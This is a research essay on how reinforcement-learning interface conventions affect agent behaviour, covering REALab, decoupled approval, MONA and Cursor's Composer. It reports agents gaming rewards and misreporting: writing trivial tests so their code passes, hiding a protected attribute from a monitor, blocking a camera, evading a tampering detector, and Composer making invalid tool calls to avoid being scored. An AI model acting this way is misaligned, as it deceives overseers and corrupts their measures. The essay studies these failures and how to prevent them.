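To train a robot to keep going past the time limit, the researchers removed the time-limit wrapper that Gym added by default and edited PPO so that it bootstrapped when an episode was cut off. The robot, Hopper, trained on episodes of only 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million steps. The length of the training episodes therefore did not set the agent's horizon when the algorithm handled their endings correctly.

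Their last experiment concerned *experience replay*, in which an algorithm stores past steps in a buffer and trains on them repeatedly. Zhang and Sutton had reported in 2017 that large buffers could badly slow learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this on one of the original tasks, a grid with a limit of 200 steps, and then changed only how the algorithm treated the limit. Learning became much faster, and buffer size made almost no difference. Their explanation for the original slowdown is that as the agent improves, it runs out of time in different places, so a large buffer fills with endings that no longer reflect its behaviour.

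On this task, most of the harm seen with large buffers came from treating a time limit as a real ending. Someone who read only the earlier result could have concluded that large buffers are harmful in themselves. The convention distorted a research conclusion, although it was a technical conclusion about memory, unrelated to myopia or oversight.

Many agents that ignore time limits still perform well. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons, including limits so long that agents rarely reach them and observations that reveal roughly how much time has passed. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* now explains the difference between an episode that reaches a terminal state and one cut off by a time limit, but each training program still has to handle the two cases differently.

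### Endings that reveal the reward

An agent can also learn information about its task from an episode's ending when its designers meant that information to come from another source. This happens in *adversarial imitation learning*, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a given reward. A second network, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the algorithm rewards the agent for actions that look like the expert's.

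Two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Ending an episode amounts to giving a reward of 0 at every later step. The agent therefore gains by prolonging the episode under the first reward and by ending it under the second, whatever the expert did.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a start, a middle position and a goal. The expert moves from the start to the middle and then to the goal. Another agent reaches the middle, returns to the start, and then repeats the expert's two moves. With a positive reward, the move to the middle earns about 0.3, the move to the goal earns 0.477, and the move back to the start earns roughly 0. At γ = 0.99, the direct route is worth 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477, or about 0.77. The detour is worth about 1.06 because the agent collects the reward for reaching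 the middle twice. Training favours the detour even though the discriminator has correctly classified the backward move as unlike the expert's behaviour.

In one test, Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for every input. The agent saw no demonstrations and got the same positive reward at every step. On Hopper, where an episode ends if the robot falls, it still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy demonstrations directly. A researcher who saw only the score might have concluded that the imitation algorithm had learned from the expert.

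The same reward failed when the task was to finish quickly. In experiments with a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks, an agent with positive rewards failed to learn from 600 human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by adding an explicit state for "the episode is over" and letting the discriminator learn a reward for it. The return at the final step then becomes

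final reward + γ/(1 − γ) × reward for being finished

At γ = 0.99, the reward for being finished counts 99 times, so it can outweigh a long run of ordinary rewards. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm tasks.

The developers of imitation, an open-source library of such algorithms, think this correction leaves a deeper problem unsolved. The choice of when an episode ends still reveals what the designer wants. In CartPole, the episode ends when the pole falls, so an algorithm can solve the task by learning only that rewards should be positive. Correcting the bias gives every algorithm an equal chance to exploit this clue but doesn't remove it.

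By default, the library now stops with an error when users try to train certain algorithms, including two adversarial imitation methods and one that learns from human preferences, on episodes of varying length. Users can override the check, and a companion project supplies fixed-length versions of common tasks. According to the imitation documentation, Christiano and colleagues used fixed-length episodes in their 2017 work on human preferences for the same reason, so that human feedback would be the agent's only guidance. An experiment on human oversight that let episode length vary could overestimate how much the agent had learned from people.

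### Rewards that arrive as a sum

The usual extension of Gym to several agents collects an action from each agent, advances the game and returns a reward to each. That reward combines the effects of the agent's own action, the other agents' actions and any changes in the environment. In PettingZoo experiments from about 2021, Terry and colleagues found that combining these effects had hidden a problem in the popular game *pursuit*.

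In *pursuit*, eight agents chase 30 randomly moving evaders around a grid. Agents that help surround an evader get 5 points each. The code moved the pursuers, then moved the evaders, and then checked for captures. A pursuer could therefore make the right move and lose the reward because an evader then moved at random. The developers removed this randomness from the reward by swapping two lines of code. They trained Ape-X DQN four times with each version, and it received more reward with the new version every time, 22.03% more on average. PPO received 16.12% more.

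The size of the gain is hard to interpret because checking for captures before the evaders move may make the game easier as well as the reward less noisy. The researchers don't make clear whether they also used the new rule to score the trained agents. If they did, some of the improvement could come from the easier game. They also say that letting the evaders move second "isn't a bug", because it is a legitimate way to make the game harder.

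Their other example, from a game called *Cleanup*, is clearly a bug. Agents in the game clean a river so that apples will grow. The interface treats the agents' actions as simultaneous, but the code carries them out one after another. Suppose both agents fire cleaning beams at a row with two dirty tiles. Agent 1's beam cleans the near tile, which lets agent 2's beam pass over it and clean the far one. If the agents swap labels but keep their positions and actions, the far tile can stay dirty. The second agent also acts on an observation that the first agent's action has already made outdated. The bug went unnoticed for years in one open-source version of the game. Terry and colleagues did not measure its effect on training.

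PettingZoo instead lets agents act one at a time, and its underlying model treats changes in the environment as a separate turn. Programmers who use this model must decide which turn produced each reward. An agent's reward may depend on what the other agents do next, so the agent receives it at the start of its next turn, through a call named `last`.

Terry and colleagues prove that the simultaneous and sequential models can represent the same games. To reproduce one simultaneous move by N agents, the sequential model uses N + 1 turns. It stores the agents' actions during the first N turns, then carries them all out and gives the rewards in the last turn. To represent a sequential game, the simultaneous model can record whose turn it is and ignore the other agents' actions.

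Both games could therefore have been written differently under the old interface. A careful programmer could have found both problems, but the combined reward did not show where to look. The published record on PettingZoo is mixed on whether turn-taking is worth its drawbacks, since the library also offers a simultaneous interface, which runs faster with very many agents.

### Environments that do not wait

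In Gym, the environment pauses between calls to `step`, so an agent can take any amount of time to choose its action. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Ramstedt and Pal (2019) argued that this is wrong for tasks in which the world keeps moving. They gave the agent exactly one time step to choose and designed an algorithm for that setting. Their algorithm outperformed Soft Actor-Critic, a leading method for continuous control, in both real-time and ordinary environments.

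*Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) adds that an environment that cannot pause needs a default behaviour for when the agent has no action ready. Gym's `step` requires an action, so a programmer has to invent one that means "nothing yet", just as they have to invent a placeholder for a reward that isn't ready.

*Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide how long to deliberate. Its versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake advance at fixed intervals whether or not the agent has finished planning. A small network sets the planning time at one, two, three or four frames, and a faster policy supplies actions during planning. In speed versions of Hex and Go, the board waits but the player's clock runs down. These versions change only the protocol for exchanging actions, not the task or the formula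 for the return.

Each extra frame spent planning delays later rewards, so the return discounts them more. Suppose γ = 0.9 and there are no rewards during planning. If acting after one frame leads to a position worth 10, that choice is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9. If planning for four frames leads to a better position worth 13, that choice is worth only 0.9⁴ × 13, or about 8.5. Under Gym's usual protocol, both choices would take one step, so the longer plan would be worth more.

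In all five games, the agent that varied its planning time beat agents with a fixed planning time. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, Muppidi and colleagues kept the average computation per frame equal, so the advantage came from using that computation at better moments. The system also worked without retraining when the game and the agent ran on separate processors.

These experiments delay actions, not rewards, but they show how a convention can make a question easy to overlook. If the environment always waits, the agent has no reason to learn when to stop thinking. But researchers had studied that question in theory for decades. Muppidi and colleagues trace their approach to work from 1991 on the value of computation, before Gym existed.

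### REALab and rewards that the agent can move

The experiments so far assume that the agent cannot interfere with the score. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. Its simulated 3D world, built at DeepMind, has no reward channel. Feedback reaches the agent through objects that it can push, carry or throw.

One of Kumar and colleagues' two criticisms of standard interfaces is that they assume *secure feedback*, meaning that the reward the agent receives always matches the true reward. This assumption is reasonable when isolated code computes a game's score, but less so when a user rates an email assistant, because the assistant can flatter or mislead the user.

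The other criticism is that standard interfaces merge the job of the *environment designer*, who decides what counts as success, with that of the *agent designer*, who chooses the training feedback. For the email assistant, success might mean satisfying the wishes the user had before any manipulation. The agent designer can't measure that directly, so they might train on ratings, demonstrations or approvals instead. In Gym, one reward normally serves both purposes, so a high score can mean either that the agent did the task or that it corrupted the measurement.

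To keep these apart, Kumar and colleagues define a *corrupt-feedback Markov decision process*. It adds a set of possible queries, a set of possible feedback and a corruption function to the usual states, actions and rewards. Each step works as follows:

1. In state S, the agent takes an action A and submits a query K, such as a request to rate a particular action.
2. The feedback provider produces the true feedback D, which depends on S and K.
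3. The action changes the state to S′.
4. The agent receives c(S′, K, D), where c is the corruption function.

The true reward, r(S, A), is used only to evaluate the agent. The agent designer chooses how the provider answers queries, but the environment determines how the answers can become corrupted.

Timing matters here because corruption depends on the state after the action, so an action can change the feedback about itself even when the judge has already formed an accurate opinion.

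REALab usually stores a number as the distance between two blocks. If the base block is at position 0 and the true reward is 1, the feedback provider puts the other block at position 1. If the agent pushes that block to 20, it reads a reward of 20 until the next update puts the block back. If the agent instead drags the base block to −20, it reads 21, and later readings stay 20 too high because the provider still measures from 0. The same mechanism can thus represent a brief distortion of one rating or a lasting change in a user's preferences.

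Kumar and colleagues present REALab as a test that an agent design can fail, but not as proof that a design is safe. The blocks are much simpler than a human supervisor, and the agents could complete the tasks without knowing what the blocks did. When the blocks were too far from the rewards, agents often failed to discover tampering, so the researchers had to adjust the distance. How often an agent tampers in REALab is therefore a poor guide to how often a deployed system would. DeepMind built the platform on an internal simulator, although the idea can be implemented elsewhere.

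### Separating the rated action from the action taken

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the companion study to REALab, tested a change to the feedback procedure. Its agents learned from approvals with γ = 0, as in MONA. With this setting, agents still have an incentive to tamper whenever an action immediately raises its own rating.

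*Decoupled approval* addresses this by having the agent choose two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other. Training then reinforces or discourages only the rated action.

The study includes a simple problem with a useful action, which deserves an approval of 1, and a tampering action, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next reading. With ordinary approval, the useful action gets 1 and the tampering action gets 10, so training favours tampering. If the agent instead takes each action half the time and separately chooses which action to ask about, tampering adds an average of 5 to the reading for either query. Queries about the useful action then average 6 and queries about tampering average 5. This preserves the true difference of 1, and the added 5 has no effect on a policy gradient on average.

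Independence within each step is not always enough. During training, the policy may go through periods in which it mostly tampers and also asks mostly about tampering, so its questions coincide with high readings. A Q-learning algorithm, which estimates the value of each action, can then treat those readings as approval of tampering. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by giving larger updates to actions that the agent rarely asks about. In the two-action problem, the corrected method favoured the useful action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs. The uncorrected method did so in 15 runs, and ordinary approval did so in none.

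Another experiment used 1,000 small, randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and four actions. An agent succeeded if its true return exceeded 80% of the return achieved by the system that supplied the approvals. Decoupled policy gradients succeeded on all 1,000 problems, and ordinary approval policy gradients succeeded on 35%.

The main REALab task, *Unlock Door*, was to collect small apples worth 1 each, open a door and collect a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback was ever wrong by more than 10.

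| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

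The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% probably reflects accidental collisions. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate. They also earned a slightly higher return than ordinary approval, but that result is less convincing because the difference is smaller than the reported variation between runs of up to 1. The difference in tampering is well outside the reported variation, although each result comes from only two runs with different random seeds.

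Ordinary reinforcement learning agents usually went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The ordinary approval agents collected apples and tampered when their route happened to pass close to a block. This large difference may not be due to the short horizon alone, because the approval agents also received better guidance, from a network that had already learned the task using the true rewards. The comparison between ordinary and decoupled approval is cleaner because both used the same guidance and γ = 0.

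Decoupling brought no clear benefit on a second task, where the overseer also penalized tampering. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents tampered in 68% of episodes, while every approval agent, decoupled or not, tampered in 1–3%. A good overseer may therefore be enough without decoupling in some settings.

Detecting tampering was less reliable. The researchers trained a detector that caught every tampering episode by an agent it had not seen before. When they used it to penalize a new agent during training, the agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering the detector.

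The mathematical guarantee for decoupled approval assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real situations. For instance, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is especially valuable, which would raise the rating of that action alone. The method also requires a person to judge actions that the agent may never carry out, which can be harder than judging visible results. In the experiments, a network supplied these judgements.

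An overseer could also rate each proposed action before the agent carries it out, so the action can't distort its own rating. Uesato and colleagues use this arrangement to explain their method but consider it impractical because the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. Gym's `step` function doesn't naturally support either procedure, and any workaround needs a training algorithm written to use it.

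Changing when the model learns would not necessarily solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues note that an agent has little or no chance to tamper if all its training data existed before it acted. They expect real systems to alternate between acting, collecting feedback and training, which gives the agent that chance again even if its weights change only between long batches. "Online feedback" here means that people judge behaviour that can influence them, whether or not the model is updated after every action.

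The history of decoupled approval suggests that Gym did not keep safety researchers from asking these questions. Uesato and colleagues build on Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents, which came two years before Gym's release. They describe their 2020 study as the first to test tampering incentives with neural networks. An interface with no place for queries or corrupted feedback may have contributed to the six-year gap, but so may the cost of human approval and the difficulty of training capable agents.

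## Experiments on short-sighted training

Decoupled approval and several other safety proposals train an agent with a discount factor of zero (γ = 0), so that it gains nothing by arranging later events in its own favour. But other parts of the training program can also reward patience. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether learners with γ = 0 are short-sighted.

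Krueger and colleagues were concerned with learners that change their own future inputs. Suppose a company judges a news recommender by how well it predicts its readers' clicks. The recommender can improve its score by making better predictions, or by changing its readers until they are easier to predict. The second method raises the score only later, so a learner that counts only the immediate score should never find it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to change future inputs *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

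### A game against one's past self

In the main test, the agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against itself one step earlier. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and its previous one.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. But cooperating moves the agent to the lower row for its next turn, where both rewards are higher by 1. An agent that always defects therefore earns −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. With a discount factor of γ, cooperating loses 1/2 now and gains 1 on the next step, which is discounted to γ, so cooperating is better only if γ is above 1/2. At γ = 0 the agent should always defect. Defection is the desired result here because it shows that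 the learner ignores the future.

REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, passed with γ = 0 and almost never cooperated. The researchers then put the same learner inside *population-based training*, which trains many copies side by side to find good settings, such as the learning rate. At fixed intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes every copy's settings. The copies still learned with γ = 0, and the procedure compared them only on their reward at the last step of each interval. Even so, they often learned to cooperate, especially when the population was large and the interval short.

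Krueger and colleagues suggest two mechanisms, the first of which is that the outer procedure works on a longer time scale. With an interval of ten steps, a copy that has been cooperating earns 0 at the tenth step, while a habitual defector earns −1/2. Selection then favours the cooperator, although no single update inside either copy rewarded cooperation. To isolate this mechanism, the researchers replaced the outer procedure with a second REINFORCE learner that maximized the total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

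Population-based training also failed with an interval of a single step, which the longer time scale can't explain. The second mechanism is the correlation between an agent's current and previous actions. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so cooperators tend to be in the better row. Suppose five copies all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the procedure replaces a second agent with a copy of it. On the next step, the second agent earns 1/2 for its first defection, but the first agent earns −1/2 because it defected on the previous step. One step later, both earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, and selection begins to remove the defectors.

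The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer procedure. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with γ = 0, estimating each action's value as its average reward. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. The agent can't see its previous action, so each average mixes rewards from both rows of the table. Long spells of defection mostly earn −1/2 and long spells of cooperation mostly earn 0, which can keep the two estimates about equal. In those three runs, both stayed near −0.07.

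This second failure depends heavily on the setup. In a larger set of experiments, Q-learning failed in 10 of 30 runs, and only after the researchers had started the agent in the cooperative state and given it one invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that preparation, it always defected. An agent that could see its previous action would also defect, because it would keep a separate average for each row and defecting would have the higher average in both. Whether γ = 0 produces short-sighted behaviour can therefore depend on what the environment includes in its observations.

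### Rotating the learners

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, runs several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. If one learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the cooperator. This brought cooperation close to the level of plain REINFORCE in most settings, and Q-learning no longer cooperated most of the time. With ten learners and an interval of one step, however, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

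The remedy, context swapping, did not work in a more realistic task. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers a topic increased their interest in it, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift, probably because the copies of the service became less alike as their readers changed, so a recommender suited to one copy was wrong for the next. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that population-based training increased it.

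Population-based training is a separate layer of software around the learner, and the learner's γ does not affect it. More ordinary choices could also select for results beyond the learner's horizon. If a company trained its email assistant with γ = 0 and then released whichever version had received the most replies over a month, it would be selecting for results over that month. Determining the horizon of a whole training process therefore requires looking at every stage that compares versions of the model.

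### What MONA rewards

Krueger and colleagues asked whether short-sighted training stays short-sighted. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied what such training prevents when it stays that way. They focused on *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score in a way its designers would not want. They call it *multi-step* when it takes at least two actions, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then do something the sensor would have caught.

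The usual answer to reward hacking is to notice it and correct the reward, which fails if the overseer can't recognize it. Farquhar and colleagues instead try to keep the agent to plans that the overseer understands. Ordinary training favours the action with the highest expected return. In state s, MONA instead picks the action a that maximizes

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward from the environment, and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. When the assistant sends the email, rᴵ is 0 because no reply has come, and rᴬ might be 0.7.

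The central theorem uses a *causal influence diagram*, a drawing with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a quantity that training maximizes. In ordinary training, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after, and every state leads to a reward that training maximizes. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under MONA, training maximizes only the reward and approval for the current action, and no arrow runs to them from states after the one that the action directly produces. The agent therefore has an incentive to control only that state, the immediate reward and the approval.

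The proof takes only a few lines because the result follows almost directly from how the diagram is drawn, so the diagram is the part to check. If it is missing an arrow, for example because a population-based procedure selects agents by their later scores, the theorem doesn't describe that training process. The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent manipulating the approval for its current action, such as by making a bad plan sound good. And because the theorem concerns only incentives, an agent can still stumble on a multi-step hack if the first move happens to look good in its own right, or may have brought the habit from earlier training.

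If the approval for each action equals the return that an expert would go on to achieve from there, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert and can do better, which pure imitation can't. Longer horizons generally bring higher reward, but Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

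### The same scores with different horizons

Two of the three experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on tasks with two steps. In the first, the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The program's score was mainly the share of the model's own tests that it passed.

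Both training methods received the same scores and differed only in whether the program's score also counted towards the tests. Invented numbers illustrate the effect. The score for the tests has a weight of 0.1, so any ten valid tests earn 0.1. Suppose the program then passes 60% of a demanding set of tests and all of a trivial set. With γ = 1, ordinary training credits the demanding tests with 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and the trivial ones with 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so it pushes the model towards trivial tests. MONA credits both sets with 0.1, so it favours neither. The model wrote reasonable tests to begin with, and MONA did not push it away from them.

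After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, with a list that was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training reached the higher measured score, but MONA did better on a separate set of good tests. The setup was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer. Without that instruction, the model was already too good at such problems to learn much.

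The second task tested hidden reasoning. The model rewrote an application without mentioning a protected characteristic of the applicant, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that knowing the characteristic raised the score, and a monitor penalized any reference to it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to carry the information from the first step to the second in a form that the monitor missed. Changing only that characteristic in the applications changed the model's decisions under ordinary training but not under MONA, where the model scored about as well as possible without the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding open references to the characteristic, and the ordinarily trained model still hid the information, so pressure from the monitor can't fully explain the hiding.

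The third environment, *Camera Dropbox*, is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, but an agent can push in both if it first blocks the camera's view with one of them.

Because the grid is small enough to solve exactly, Farquhar and colleagues could try every horizon from one step to the full 50. With good approvals, agents with short horizons delivered one box, and more agents blocked the camera as the horizon grew. When the researchers added random errors to the approvals, short-sighted agents failed at the task more often, and good results required a somewhat longer horizon. Even with large errors, agents within a certain range of horizons mostly did the task without blocking the camera. That safe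 range extended further in a variant where blocking the camera took two or three boxes. A developer who doesn't know how many steps the simplest hack takes can't tell where the range ends.

In another test in the grid, the researchers checked whether MONA works only by keeping agents from discovering the hack. They started PPO from an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this behaviour in about as many steps as it needed to teach the intended behaviour from scratch, which suggests that the incentive itself had changed.

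The researchers built all three environments so that ordinary training would lead to a hack. In a fourth, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents tried collusion but never settled on it, so the two methods gave the same result and the paper reports the experiment as inconclusive.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that lists MONA among the remedies for deceptive agents, warns that rewarding only the final state leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained. In the two language-model tasks, however, scoring every step did not prevent multi-step hacks as long as ordinary training also credited earlier steps with later scores.

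### When approval comes from a simulation

In another experiment, the researchers kept the horizon at a single step but changed the source of the approval. Instead of asking a model to rate the rewritten application, they gave the application to a frozen copy of the decision-maker, which training did not alter, and used the quality of the resulting decision as the approval. The reward hacking returned, even though the approval was now based on a result rather than an opinion, because the agent learned to write texts that led the frozen model to use the protected characteristic.

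The optimization horizon was unchanged, but the approval now depended on what happened later. This adds an arrow in the diagram from a later event to the approval, so the theorem no longer applies.

### What counts as one step

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that fit into one step, so its protection depends on where steps begin and end. According to Farquhar and colleagues, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could act on. The interface determines when the agent receives either one.

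In the programming task, MONA's effect depends on how the interface divides the exchange into steps. The model wrote its tests in one response and its program in the next. If the interface had collected both in one response and returned one score, the exchange would have been a single step. A response with trivial tests would then receive 1.1 and one with demanding tests 0.7, even at γ = 0. The model's behaviour would be the same, but it would count as a single-step hack, and MONA would reinforce it.

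Software for training tool-using agents can easily change what counts as a step. If each rollout gets one score, an hour of tool calls can count as a single step, and a developer could describe this as training with a one-step horizon.

In their advice on choosing the size of a step, Farquhar and colleagues write that most environments have a "natural step size", such as a turn of dialogue or a single HTTP call (one request to a web server). These are units of communication between programs, and they are a poor guide to how much harm an action can do or how well a person can judge it. A single HTTP call might fetch a weather forecast or empty a bank account.

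This is about as close as the research literature comes to treating a software convention as a fact about the task. Farquhar and colleagues start from the natural unit, but they let a safety requirement overrule it. They say that a step must be safely smaller than anything with which the agent could do unacceptable damage, and elsewhere that it should be the largest unit the designers can evaluate accurately. For a highly capable agent, they add, that size may be small and hard to determine.

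The software must also implement the short horizon correctly. With policy gradients, Farquhar and colleagues record whole episodes, then split them into one-step episodes before the update, adding any approvals the environment has not supplied. The environment's interface needs no change, but the training program must match each approval to the right action.

### Later tests of MONA

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, rebuilt the gridworld code to run several environments in parallel and added a check that rewards stay attached to the right steps. In the published results, ordinary PPO hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and MONA in none. But Heath took these figures from data that Google DeepMind had released with the code, so they do not independently replicate the PPO result.

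Heath's new experiments replaced the perfect approvals with learned ones. One simple model predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted whether it would lead to hacking, and the approval was the first prediction minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it delivered a single box in only 11.9% of cases, against 99.9% with perfect approvals. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails has little chance to hack the reward. The run also lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. Heath acknowledges these limits and leaves to future work the approvals based on simulated outcomes, the kind that caused trouble in the original study.

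A study of chat models illustrates the kind of reward hacking that MONA does not prevent. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model on whole conversations with a simulated user, with a reward model scoring each reply. The scores kept rising while performance on a separate benchmark, MindEval, improved and then fell. The model used many of the same tricks as when trained on single replies, such as asking several questions at once. Each trick fits within one reply and raises that reply's score, so a shorter horizon would not remove the incentive.

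### Judging with hindsight

The shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues seem to conflict with the MONA study's results. Their assistants became more honest when judges learned how a purchase had turned out, but the agents in the MONA study began reward hacking again when approvals depended on results.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two estimates of an interaction's value. *Foresight value* is what the user expects after talking to the assistant, which the assistant can raise by creating false hopes. *Hindsight value* comes from a separate simulation of what happens next, which must not treat the assistant's claims as facts. If the assistant falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the customer may buy it, but the simulated television still has the resolution listed in the product data. The false claim then leads to a bad purchase and a low rating. In theory, the simulation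 can even use the assistant's own model of the world, as long as the conversation does not influence the predictions.

The method had similar benefits for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. It worked with both PPO, which scores fresh answers during training, and direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of compared answers. The benefit therefore did not depend on generating fresh answers during training.

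A language model supplied the training ratings, so Liang and colleagues also tested two of the trained assistants on 200 people. Participants rated an assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
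| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received almost the same immediate ratings. A company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant, although customers who used it made much better decisions.

The main MONA comparison changed the horizon but not the judge's information, while Liang and colleagues changed the judge's information but not the training method. Only the experiment with the frozen decision-maker conflicts with their findings, because it also gave the judge more information about results but led to a worse outcome.

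The difference lies in what the agent could influence. In the shopping task, the assistant could mislead the customer but not change the television. In the application task, the supposed outcome was a decision by a model that read the agent's text, so the agent could influence it directly. Hindsight helps when the agent cannot change the facts it reveals, but it can do harm otherwise.

In response to the shopping study, Farquhar and colleagues class telling users what they want to hear as a single-step hack, which MONA can't prevent. They argue that for future systems beyond human ability, it would be safer to keep judging by foresight and to fix single-step hacks by other means, such as giving overseers better tools. Neither study tests this prediction, which concerns systems that can corrupt almost any measure of their results. For current systems, Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA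 probably unnecessary and recommend closer monitoring first, so their advice gives a company little reason to avoid hindsight ratings for a shopping assistant today. Liang and colleagues note that a simple simulated outcome may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages, which is also when an agent has the most opportunities to interfere.

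## Deployed systems that learn from their users

Liang and colleagues trained their shopping assistants with simulated customers, and the standard trainers can't receive reactions from real ones. Some developers have built their own way to collect those reactions. Their users are busy with other things, respond when they like and mostly don't give scores, so someone has to decide which reactions count as rewards.

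### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent that can run on the company's own model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how Cursor trains Composer on its customers' reactions. The company first used the method on Tab, its model for completing code as a programmer types. Jackson and colleagues call that result "highly effective" but give no figures.

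Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, converts the responses into rewards, computes new weights and runs the new version through its test suites. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases that version and repeats the cycle, which takes about five hours.

Part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes, and feedback on an edit usually comes within an hour of the suggestion. Cursor hasn't published the reward formula. It measures whether edits stay in the codebase and whether users send a dissatisfied follow-up, and the formula could plausibly include both, but Jackson and colleagues present them only as results. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, the training made edits 2.28% more likely to persist and dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less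 likely. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or a margin of error. The figures are for Composer 1.5, and Cursor has since released Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

If each training step takes ten minutes, an answer that waits an hour for feedback will be six updates old, beyond the usual default age limits in training libraries. With a five-hour cycle, the same answer can still come from the current weights. Cursor keeps its data fresh partly by updating slowly enough for people to react. Jackson and colleagues want fresh data because user feedback is noisy and because training on older answers makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A reply that came the next morning would still be too late, since Cursor might have released three newer versions by then.

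One of the two ways Composer learned to avoid being scored was to make invalid tool calls on tasks it would probably fail, because Cursor originally discarded examples containing such calls. Suppose Composer has a 30% chance of success at a task, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. Valid attempts then average −0.4, so training discourages them but not the invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. TRL's connector for ORS environments also ignores attempts that have no score. That is reasonable when an assistant is still waiting for a reply, but Cursor's experience suggests it is risky when the agent can influence whether a score arrives.

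Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward. OpenAI monitors training for more dangerous behaviour with the layered system described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI already required monitoring for all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model.

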